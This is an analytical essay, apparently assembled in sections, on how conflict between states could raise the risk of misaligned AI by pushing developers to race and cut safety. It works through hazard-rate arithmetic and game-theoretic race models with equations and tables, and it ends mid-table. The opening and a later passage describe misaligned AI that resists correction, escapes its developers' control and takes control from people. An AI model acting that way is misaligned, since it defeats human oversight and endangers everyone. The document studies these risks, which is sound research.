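# How conflict between states could raise the risk of misaligned AI through racing

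## What it means for conflict to raise misalignment risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their goals line by line, and a system can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. The fear is that a capable enough misaligned system would resist correction and take control away from people. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books' blog, said that researchers working on the problem have found it much harder than one might have thought.

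Many writers hold that hostility between powerful states makes a catastrophe from misaligned AI more likely. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a breakdown in international relations might push nations into more technological competition, and that this could increase the risk from AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours similarly argues in its profile *Great power conflict* that tense relations could cause countries to neglect safety in order to develop technology faster. These claims are tentative and don't include an estimate of how large the effect would be.

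The claim is that conflict raises misalignment risk in four steps, together called the race channel. First, conflict changes what the competitors in a race stand to win or lose, or the conditions under which they race. Second, developers or governments respond by cutting safety work. Third, the AI systems they build are less well aligned or less thoroughly tested as a result. Fourth, this increases the chance of catastrophe.

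Any one of the links can fail while the others hold. Two governments may be hostile over a border without either thinking that AI will settle the dispute, or companies may already be racing so hard for customers that a diplomatic crisis adds no pressure. A hurried developer may cut other things before safety, particularly if an accident would give its rival the lead. The safety work it does drop may have been doing little good. And a badly tested system may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, or somebody may catch the fault in time. If four links each hold with probability 0.7, independently of one another, the probability that all four hold is 0.24.

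Conflict can also raise misalignment risk without a race. McAleese notes, for example, that coordination between countries and between AI laboratories becomes much harder once relations worsen.

### Hazard rates

The effect of conflict on risk can be measured as a change in the misalignment hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding the hazard up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe within that period is 1 − e^(−H).

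If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if it has not already happened.

The gap between H and the probability grows as H does. Historians count about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years. From this, 80,000 Hours derives a naive estimate of 2 percent a year, which gives an 80 percent chance of at least one such war in 80 years (H = 1.6). Doubling that rate would raise the probability only to 96 percent, whereas doubling the 1-percent-a-month hazard raises the year's probability from 11 to 21 percent. A claim that conflict "doubles the risk" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the hazard or the probability doubles.

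Wars can be counted in the historical record, but the record cannot show whether the rate of great-power war has fallen. Under the constant 2 percent model, the 80 years of great-power peace since 1945 had about a 20 percent chance of happening by luck. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so every estimate of misalignment hazard in the literature is a judgement or the output of a model. Ord told Fitch that this is true of existential risks in general, because nobody can run the trial many times, and estimates have to rest on whatever evidence exists and on reasoning about the future.

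### Calm, rivalry and war

The constant-rate model is flawed because, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, the risk of war changes over time and one year's risk depends on the last. The standard fix is a multi-state model, in which the world is in one of several conditions (here calm, rivalry or war) and moves between them at given rates. Each condition has its own misalignment hazard.

The same profile describes a "tension metre", a kind of thermometer for relations between great powers, which helps distinguish the conditions. It would have hit its maximum in the Second World War and read low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. The Cold War shows that rivalry can be dangerous even when the rivals never fight each other directly. The metre would have read fairly high then, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986.

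In an invented example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a month in calm, 0.2 percent in rivalry and 0.5 percent in war. Ten years of calm give H = 0.12 and an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Five years of calm, four of rivalry and one of war give H = 0.216 and a 19 percent chance. Compared with calm, the four years of rivalry and the one year of war each add 0.048 to H. War has the higher hazard, but rivalry can last for decades, and a model that included only war would miss half of the increase in this example.

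Conflict enters such a model through the hazards and the rates of movement between calm, rivalry and war. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is roughly 1.4 percent a year, but a multi-state model would replace this average with a lower rate of war during calm and a higher one during rivalry. AI may also affect these rates. Countries that expect powerful AI to give them an advantage seem to have a reason to race for it, and 80,000 Hours warns that the race can worsen the tension. So a correlation between hostility and careless AI development would not by itself show which caused the other.

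The remaining choice is how the hazard depends on the level of hostility. This is the model's functional form, and it matters more than it may seem to. Compare three rules:

- War doubles the hazard. This would make sense if war thinned out the safety work on every system that developers were building anyway.
- War adds a fixed amount, say 0.1 percentage points a month. War might do this by bringing into being military systems that nobody would have built in peacetime.
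- Nothing changes until hostility passes a threshold, and then the hazard jumps. A government taking over its national laboratories might be such a point.

If the hazard in calm is 0.1 percent a month, all three rules can give a hazard of 0.2 percent in war, so observing a single war could not show which rule is right. But the rules have different implications for policy. Suppose that better alignment methods cut the hazard in calm by nine tenths, to 0.01 percent. Under the doubling rule, the war hazard falls to 0.02 percent. Under the adding rule, it falls only to 0.11 percent, because the better methods don't reduce the 0.1 percentage points that war adds. Under the threshold rule, diplomacy that eases a rivalry improves AI safety only if it keeps the world from crossing the threshold.

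### Ord's risk factor

The best-known estimate of how much war adds to existential risk comes from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord defines an existential risk as a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, and a risk factor as something that raises the total risk by making other threats worse, whether or not it is such a threat itself. Great-power war is Ord's main example of a risk factor. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview from the same year, Ord imagines a button that would rule out great-power war for the coming century and considers how much pressing it would reduce the total risk. Ord's answer was "something like a tenth", because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Ord put the total risk for the century at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in 60.

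Ord's estimate that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk this century is a considered guess, and he presents it as one. It covers all existential risks, including engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI racing. Removing a tenth of Ord's one-in-six total risk leaves 15 percent. If there is a one-in-three chance of a great-power war this century, and all the extra risk falls in the case where it happens, then the risk is about 15 percent without a war and 20 percent with one, a rise of a third. Suppose, more extremely, that the whole effect runs through AI, for which McAleese reports Ord's estimate as about 10 percent over the century. AI risk would then be roughly 8 percent without a war and 13 percent with one, a rise of 60 percent. Ord's figure therefore implies a much smaller effect than a several-fold increase in misalignment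 risk.

Two things complicate this arithmetic. Ord's button also removes the fear of war, so part of the tenth belongs to peacetime rivalry, which leaves less for war itself. However, the chance of war may have risen since Ord made the estimate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord quotes the remark in *The Precipice* that a great-power war within the decade seemed "almost unthinkable", and contrasts it with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ord judged in 2024 that the nuclear situation was markedly worse than anyone had anticipated when the book was being written.

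These shares do not add up to one, because risk factors overlap and removing one changes how much removing another would achieve. Ord is also wary of stories that need two unlikely disasters at once, since two independent events that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance will both happen only one time in ten thousand. The argument about war and AI avoids this problem because, on the estimates above, neither event is that rare. A factor that shifts a large risk by even a modest fraction can matter a great deal.

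### Danger per month and danger per advance

Hazard rates fit some dangers more naturally than others. McAleese borrows the distinction between state risk and step risk from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts, as with asteroid strikes. Step risk comes from a transition, so it spikes when the transition happens and does not grow with the wait beforehand. McAleese treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step that either ends in catastrophe or produces an aligned superintelligence that removes the remaining risks.

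One can also picture AI development as many smaller steps, one for each advance in capability. The hazard per month is then roughly the number of advances per month times the danger of each, and conflict could raise either number. Ten advances that each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe carry a 9.6 percent chance in total, whether they take ten years or two. A race that only compresses the same advances from ten years into two multiplies the monthly hazard by five but does not change the eventual probability of catastrophe.

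A race does lasting harm only if haste makes the steps themselves more dangerous. McAleese guesses that it does. He estimates that if a superintelligence had arrived in 2022, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 50 percent, and that each further year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point. On these estimates, a conflict that brought superintelligence forward by five years would add about five points. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, and they assume steady progress, though research could easily advance in jumps. For comparison, McAleese puts the state risk that accumulates from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times less than the yearly reduction McAleese expects from research.

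Besides the risk from each step, though, AI carries a risk that accumulates over time, because misaligned systems already at work in companies and armies are a danger every day they run.

### Why a competitor would cut safety

The causal chain depends mainly on how competitors respond to pressure. Nearly every formal model derives that response from one assumption, the safety–performance trade-off, under which effort or time that a competitor spends on safety lowers its chance of winning. McAleese supports this assumption by arguing that building an aligned superintelligence requires solving two problems, how to make it intelligent and how to align it. A careless builder needs to solve only the first, so it may well finish sooner. Nuclear fusion is the supporting example, since the hydrogen bomb dates from the 1950s but power stations that run on controlled fusion still do not exist.

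One technology's history is weak evidence for the trade-off, and some safety work surely helps developers compete, since a system that ignores its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. But where the trade-off holds, game theory shows how sensible competitors can reach an outcome none of them likes. The key concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

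In a simple model, two developers compete, and each can be careful or fast. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 percent of the time and a fast winner 25 percent. Developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win, and a fast one beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. Each developer values winning safely at 100 and a disaster at 0, whichever of them causes it. The value it places on its rival winning safely depends on their relations, and is 90 when they are friendly and 0 when they are hostile.

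| One developer's choice | Rival's choice | Value to that developer, friendly | Value to that developer, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 90.3 | 47.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 77.1 | 60.0 |
| Careful | Fast | 73.0 | 19.0 |
| Fast | Fast | 71.3 | 37.5 |

Between friends, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be careful. If they are enemies, going fast is always the better choice. Both then go fast, the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 25 percent, and each developer's payoff is 37.5 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were careful. Neither gains by slowing down alone, but a rule that bound them both to be careful would leave both better off.

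Hostility produces this result only if speed also raises a developer's chance of winning by enough to outweigh the extra danger. If a fast developer's chance of beating a careful one falls from 80 to 55 percent, care is again the better choice, even between enemies who hate losing just as much as before.

### Firms and states

The two developers in that example could be companies or states, and much of the literature doesn't keep the two apart. The races that Ord describes in *The Precipice Revisited* are commercial and did not require any state to threaten another. OpenAI and DeepMind were racing first, then Anthropic joined them, and the largest companies on Earth entered in 2023. Ord says that people had long known the danger that developers would cut corners on safety to reach advanced AI first.

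Most of the formal models likewise describe development teams or companies, and writers on international conflict then apply them to governments. Some of the logic carries over, but states differ from companies in ways that affect the risk. A state that loses a race may fear for its independence, a far worse prospect than the bankruptcy a company might face. A government can also impose a common rule on all the companies in its country, whereas states have no authority above them and must rely on treaties, which are hardest to get when relations are at their worst.

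The causal story also has an extra stage where private companies build the AI, because hostility between governments then affects the laboratories only through government actions, such as offering contracts, waiving regulations or giving orders. Not all of these actions would necessarily encourage haste. A government that merged its country's laboratories into one wartime project would intensify the race with other states but end the race among those laboratories. Safety might even improve if the domestic race had been the main reason for cutting corners. So raising the stakes in a model fitted to companies in peacetime is not enough to make it a model of states at war.

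## One-shot race models: enmity, decisiveness and what rivals know about each other

The developers in the earlier example could only be careful or fast. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let competitors choose any level of safety from none to total. The paper also appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models extend its model. That model is one-shot, meaning that all competitors choose at the same time and none can respond to the others' choices.

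### The basic race

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect, because only the winner's AI runs.

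The upper limit μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 on average, and a team that drops every precaution gains only 1. If μ is 0.5, the average gap is 0.17, and a reckless team can beat a careful one that is far more capable.

Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The friendly developers in the earlier example had an enmity of 0.1 and the hostile ones an enmity of 1.

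In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. When this changes the result, the team gains es, because its own victory is worth s and a rival's is worth (1 − e)s. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the chance that its AI causes a disaster rises by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n.

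In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so doubling either one has the same effect on the risk.

### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, but a weak one can win only by cutting safety. Balancing gain against loss as before gives the condition es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x for a team with capability x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/q, where q = e(n − 1) + 1, and a team with a capability of q or more chooses total safety. The strongest team still wins,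 so a disaster is likely only if all the teams are weak.

If all capabilities are public, the race depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two teams. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ. If the leader's safety is s, winning this way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these are equal, at s = Δ/e. If it went higher, the runner-up would overtake. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 if enmity is 0.5 but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. So the runner-up's hostility makes the leader less careful, even though the runner-up never wins.

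Averaging over the random capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster:

| What teams know | Probability of disaster | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) | μ < en |
| | 0 | μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | 1 − n × μ/((n + 1)q) | μ < q |
| | qⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) | μ ≥ q |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | μ < e |
| | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) | μ ≥ e |

With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

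| What teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 62% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 56% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity in every row, but at different rates. When teams know nothing, enmity has no effect until it passes 0.5, and then the risk climbs steeply before flattening out. When everything is public, the risk in this example is e − e²/3, which is zero without enmity and rises as soon as there is any. A reconciliation that cut enmity from 1 to 0.5 would eliminate the risk in the first row but only a sixth of it in the second.

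In the private case, risk approaches 33 percent rather than zero as enmity approaches zero. A weak team that raised its safety alone would lose to a still weaker team taking even bigger risks, so it has no reason to be careful even when it hardly minds losing. This result depends on the team with the highest score always winning, and it disappears once luck plays a part.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, μ at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 percent. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. If μ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because the winner would be reckless only if all five teams were weak.

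Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's. It is less clear whether secrecy, where each team knows only its own capability, is safer than openness, where teams know everyone's. At μ = 1, openness is safer unless enmity is at its maximum, when the two are equal. Increasing μ favors secrecy, because the chance that both teams are weak, which makes secrecy risky, shrinks in proportion to 1/μ², while the chance that they are close together, which makes openness risky, shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. With μ = 3 and enmity 1, the risk is 15 percent under secrecy and 30 percent under openness.

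### Adding luck

In the basic race, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. Real research is less predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states for a powerful military technology using a contest success function. This is a formula that turns the competitors' performance into their chances of winning. Economists use such functions to study innovation races, and political scientists use them to study wars.

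As before, each state's capability x is a random number between 0 and μ, and its performance is k = x − s. The probability that state i beats state j is

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in performance wins 55 percent of the time at m = 2, 62 percent at m = 5 and 73 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the two-team version of the basic race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching among many ideas for one that works and high when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one.

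The payoffs are otherwise the same. Writing enmity as η, state i expects

sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins).

When neither state knows any capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(2ηD), capped at 1, where D lies between 0 and 1 and rises with decisiveness, m. With μ = 1, D is 0.73 at m = 5 and 0.86 at m = 10, and it approaches 1 as the role of luck shrinks to zero. At maximum enmity (η = 1), the risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, 31 percent at m = 5 and 42 percent at m = 10, compared with 50 percent in the basic race.

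Luck also raises the threshold at which enmity begins to matter. In this example, it is 0.5 in the basic race, 0.58 at m = 10 and 0.69 at m = 5. At m = 2, even states that consider losing as bad as disaster choose total safety, because cutting corners gains them too little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, when capabilities are unknown or private, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of the public case, risk rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m is above 20.

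Their payoffs also have a simple solution when two states are exactly level and both know it. Each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη) or 1, whichever is smaller, where m is decisiveness and η is enmity. If enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, 60 percent at m = 5 and 80 percent at m = 10. In this case the risk depends only on the product of enmity and decisiveness, so doubling enmity and halving decisiveness leaves it unchanged.

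### When revealing capabilities helps

Publishing both states' capabilities can have opposing effects, depending on the gap between them. If the gap is wide, both states compete less, because the one behind has little chance of winning. They cut back sharply on safety if the gap is narrow, since a small edge could decide the race.

Solving the payoffs for particular gaps shows both effects. With m = 5 and enmity 1, the risk is 60 percent if the states know they are level, 47 percent if they know the gap is 0.5 and 17 percent if they know it is 1. In the basic race, the risks at these gaps are 100, 50 and 0 percent. Luck makes a close race safer but a lopsided one more dangerous, because the laggard sometimes wins. With a gap of 1 and m = 5, the laggard wins about one time in five, with a safety level of only 0.25.

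Which effect dominates depends on decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), secrecy is more dangerous than openness when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and openness is more dangerous above that. In their explanation, states that know they are level raise their safety sharply as decisiveness falls, because the speed they gain by cutting corners helps them much less. States that can't see each other don't know whether they are level or one of them is hopelessly behind, so they raise their safety more slowly.

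For a perfectly decisive race, the formulas in the table above give an exact condition. If μ is at least η + 1, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when

μ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η).

The published article has a cube where the first square should be, which makes the threshold too high. At an enmity of 0.5, openness becomes the more dangerous policy once μ passes 1.67, but the printed version gives 2.42. At an enmity of 0.9, the crossover is at a μ of about 1.44, which is outside the condition's range. The main example uses that value of μ, so when luck plays no part, the two policies there are about equally dangerous, each with a 49 percent risk.

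The earlier warning about information is therefore weaker than it looked. Armstrong and colleagues found cases where openness is dangerous, but they assumed the most decisive race possible. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the basic race model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about how to make progress. The laboratories' behaviour fits their model, but it could also be explained by low enmity or by safety work that helps sell products.

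### When the loser's system is dangerous too

In the models described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption suits a technology that one state switches on once, but the loser may also run dangerous tests or deploy its own AI system. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. The weight γ ranges from 1, where only the winner's safety matters, to 0.5, where both matter equally.

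Lower values of γ make the race more dangerous, partly because safety becomes a public good. A state that slows down for safety bears the whole loss of speed, but if it wins, its care now reduces only part of the risk. If it loses, its care mostly makes a rival's victory safer, and it values that victory less than its own. The loser is also likely to be the less capable state, which usually takes less care.

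If capabilities are unknown, the earlier equilibrium safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η), as long as the result is not above 1. In the basic race with two teams and μ = 1, giving both teams equal weight raises the risk from 0 to 25 percent at an enmity of 0.5, and from 50 to 75 percent at an enmity of 1. When enmity is below its maximum, weak states take more care, because their safety now matters to them even if they lose. This lowers the risk, but in the simulations it was not enough to offset the effects that raise it.

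This version fits misaligned AI better than the original in at least one respect, since a sufficiently capable AI system that escapes its developers' control is dangerous even if they were not the first to build one. How close γ is to 0.5 depends on how far behind the losers are.

### What enmity measures

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity can be high because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would threaten a state's security. States would have little reason to cut corners on a next-generation tank, even against a hated enemy, because being second to build it would do them little harm. As enmity rises, states in their model either keep safety the same or reduce it, whatever they know about each other. Risk rises most steeply with enmity when the race is decisive and the loser's safety also matters. Such a race can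 approach its maximum danger while enmity is still low.

Enmity is really a ratio, since it compares the harm from losing with the harm from a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, separate the two. In their model of two states, W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of a disaster, both measured against the value of a safe victory. Converted to the units of the basic race, enmity is

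e = W/(1 + C).

If W is 1, enmity is 1 when C is 0 and 0.25 when C is 3. A government's enmity rises if it comes to believe that defeat means subjugation, and falls if it comes to believe that uncontrolled AI means extinction. War could lead a government to either belief, though the first seems much more likely.

Roussel and colleagues also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing development, which carries no risk, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. For evenly matched states that are fairly sure the technology is possible, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if enmity is at most 0.39. A state would pause while its rival raced only if enmity were below about 0.10. Between those values, both states will pause or both will race, depending on what each expects of the other. In this model, a conflict that pushes enmity even slightly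 above 0.39 would therefore end an existing pause and raise the risk from zero to 15 percent.

Governments may also differ in how much they care about avoiding disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies care more, because they tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. If that is right, races involving autocracies are more dangerous, partly because democracies cut back on their own safety in response to a reckless rival. However, the evidence on casualties comes from conventional warfare, so it is weak evidence of how a government would treat a warning from its AI researchers.

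Agreements can lower enmity as well as raise the prospects of peace. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If companies pledge half, and regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls by three eighths. In the example with two teams, μ = 1 and no information, this would cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster from 38 percent to zero. But the clause works only if the other companies believe the winner will keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues note that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

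### What a war would change

War would almost certainly raise enmity between the two sides, and it would probably also increase secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, and governments at war have further reasons to hide what they can do.

These two changes don't always move risk in the same direction. Suppose two rivals with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's capabilities in peacetime, and war raises their enmity to 1 and hides those capabilities. In the basic race with μ = 1, the risk rises from 42 to 67 percent. With μ = 3, it falls from 16 to 15 percent, because secrecy lowers the risk slightly more than the added enmity raises it.

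The effect on decisiveness is harder to guess. A wartime government might concentrate on methods that already work and fund them heavily, which would make the result more predictable. But sabotage, or the loss of a chip supplier, could make the result depend more on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races become more decisive as the technology nears completion, and they cite the growing confidence of the atomic scientists during the Second World War. On that view, a war late in the development of AI is more dangerous than an early one.

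War could also reduce the number of competitors. Suppose five laboratories with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. With no information and μ = 1, the risk falls from 60 to 50 percent, because the number of teams falls by more than half while enmity only doubles. If there had been only two or three laboratories before the war, the same change would have increased the risk.

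Both models leave out money, since they fix capability before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that technology races tend to be too short for states to expand their military budgets much. But a war economy can move resources quickly. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but may raise or lower the chance that it proves disastrous, depending on market size. States might also spend part of a wartime budget on safety.

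The models support the claim that greater enmity raises the risk or leaves it unchanged if everything else stays the same, but a real war would change most other things too.

### How much the assumptions matter

In these models, a disaster harms every team equally. That is reasonable for human extinction, and Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that igniting the atmosphere would be equally bad for all states. But many AI accidents would mainly hurt the country that caused them. If a rival's disaster leaves a team half as well off as winning would, the risk of disaster in the example with two teams, no information and an enmity of 1 falls from 50 to 33 percent. Teams have less reason to race because losing to a reckless rival is less bad for them. The models therefore overstate the incentive to race when accidents would stay local, though this is little reassurance about the worst cases of misalignment.

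Another assumption is that enmity never exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that some teams might hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave such cases out. A government fighting for survival might feel this way. With two teams and μ = 1, extending the formulas to an enmity of 2 raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent when teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 67 to 78 percent when they know only their own. When all capabilities are public, the risk stays at 67 percent, because at an enmity of 1 the runner-up is already willing to give up all its safety and can't cut it further.

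The most important assumption is that safety always reduces speed. Some safety work doesn't, because it also makes a better product. If the first 0.3 of safety takes away no speed, no team will choose less than 0.3, but a team that would have chosen 0.5 still will, because any further safety slows it as much as before. Reducing the speed lost to each additional unit of safety helps more. If each unit of safety takes away only half a unit of speed, the equilibrium level of safety doubles to 2μ/(en), the same effect as halving enmity. In the example with no information and an enmity of 1, this alone would cut the risk from 50 percent to zero. Safety methods that slow teams down less could therefore offset a great deal of hostility, if researchers can find them.

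The models also assume that a team can eliminate the risk of disaster by going slowly enough. Nobody knows how to do that for advanced AI. If the best available methods left a 10 percent chance of disaster however carefully a team applied them, peace could not bring the risk below 10 percent, and the formulas would overstate how much of the danger comes from conflict.

Finally, the race has only one round, so a state cannot watch its rival, slow down if the rival does, and speed up again if the rival cheats. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) instead models firms that can stop developing AI at any time. When the danger is high relative to profits, these firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they can see each other stopping.

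Secrecy does harm that a one-shot model can't capture. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by the economists Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. This matters in practice because outsiders see an AI company's released systems before they learn what it has built internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its model of AI firms. Even Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas sometimes favour secrecy, warn that it can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

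## A race over time in which the side behind cuts corners

The one-shot models leave out the option of holding back a dangerous technology until it is better understood. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes that option for two states, one ahead of the other, in every period of a race. The paper is a working draft labelled preliminary. It opens with the Trinity nuclear test of 1945 but is mainly about rival powers' use of AI in weapons, intelligence and cyberwarfare.

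### The rules

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it can wait or deploy the technology. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, each state has a probability α of moving up a level before the next period. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any danger.

A state below level 3 can choose full deployment, using the most capable version its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can also choose partial deployment, using a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, so it must deploy fully or wait.

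A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The probability of disaster is δ0 for full deployment and δ1 for partial deployment. The probability of harmless failure depends on the version, and is σ1 for the level 1 version and σ2 for the level 2 version. In the paper's main example, α = 0.25, δ1 = 0.05, σ1 = 0.5 and σ2 = 0.05, while δ0 varies. If δ0 is 0.25, the options are:

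| Deployment | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, at level 2 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Partial, at level 2 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Full, at level 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If both states deploy, the more capable version goes first, and the other gets its chance only if the first fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. As in the one-shot models, e is enmity. It is always below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

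Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which each state's choice depends only on the two current knowledge levels, not on past behavior. Where there are several, they use the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Their results are therefore best cases, and real rivals may fail to coordinate on that equilibrium.

### Why the risk jumps

Suppose one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and full deployment has a 25 percent chance of disaster. Solving the model for different levels of enmity gives the following risks that the race ends in disaster:

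| Enmity | What the states do | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | Both wait until one reaches level 3 | 0% |
| 0.20 to 0.32 | Both wait, but deploy partially if they become level at 2 | 3.7% |
| 0.32 to 0.39 | The leader deploys partially and the laggard waits; if level at 2, both deploy partially | 8.1% |
| 0.39 to 0.48 | The leader deploys partially and the laggard waits; if level at 2, both deploy fully | 10.4% |
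| Above 0.48 | Both always deploy fully | 26.7% |

Within each row, extra enmity makes losing worse but doesn't change what either state does, so the risk stays the same. At the boundaries between rows, one state's best choice changes, and the other may change its choice in response. The last jump in risk is the largest because the laggard stops waiting and deploys its only version fully despite the risk. The leader then deploys fully too, because the laggard might win or cause a disaster before a slow, careful attempt could finish.

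The first boundary is easy to derive. Two states that are level and both waiting each have an even chance of winning, which is worth −e/2. Let p = 1 − σ1 be the probability that a level 1 version ends the race, whether by victory or disaster. A state that deploys partially gains e/2 if it wins, which has probability p − δ1, and loses 1 − e/2 if it causes a disaster, which has probability δ1. The gain exceeds the loss when

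e × p > 2δ1.

With p = 0.5 and δ1 = 0.05, that happens once enmity passes 0.20.

Jumps also appear if enmity is fixed and the danger of full deployment varies. At an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that the safest equilibrium changes when that danger passes about 17 percent and again when it passes about 20 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, solving the model gives changes at about 30.5 and 33.7 percent. The more hostile states keep deploying fully at levels of danger that would make the less hostile ones hold back.

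| Danger of full deployment | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
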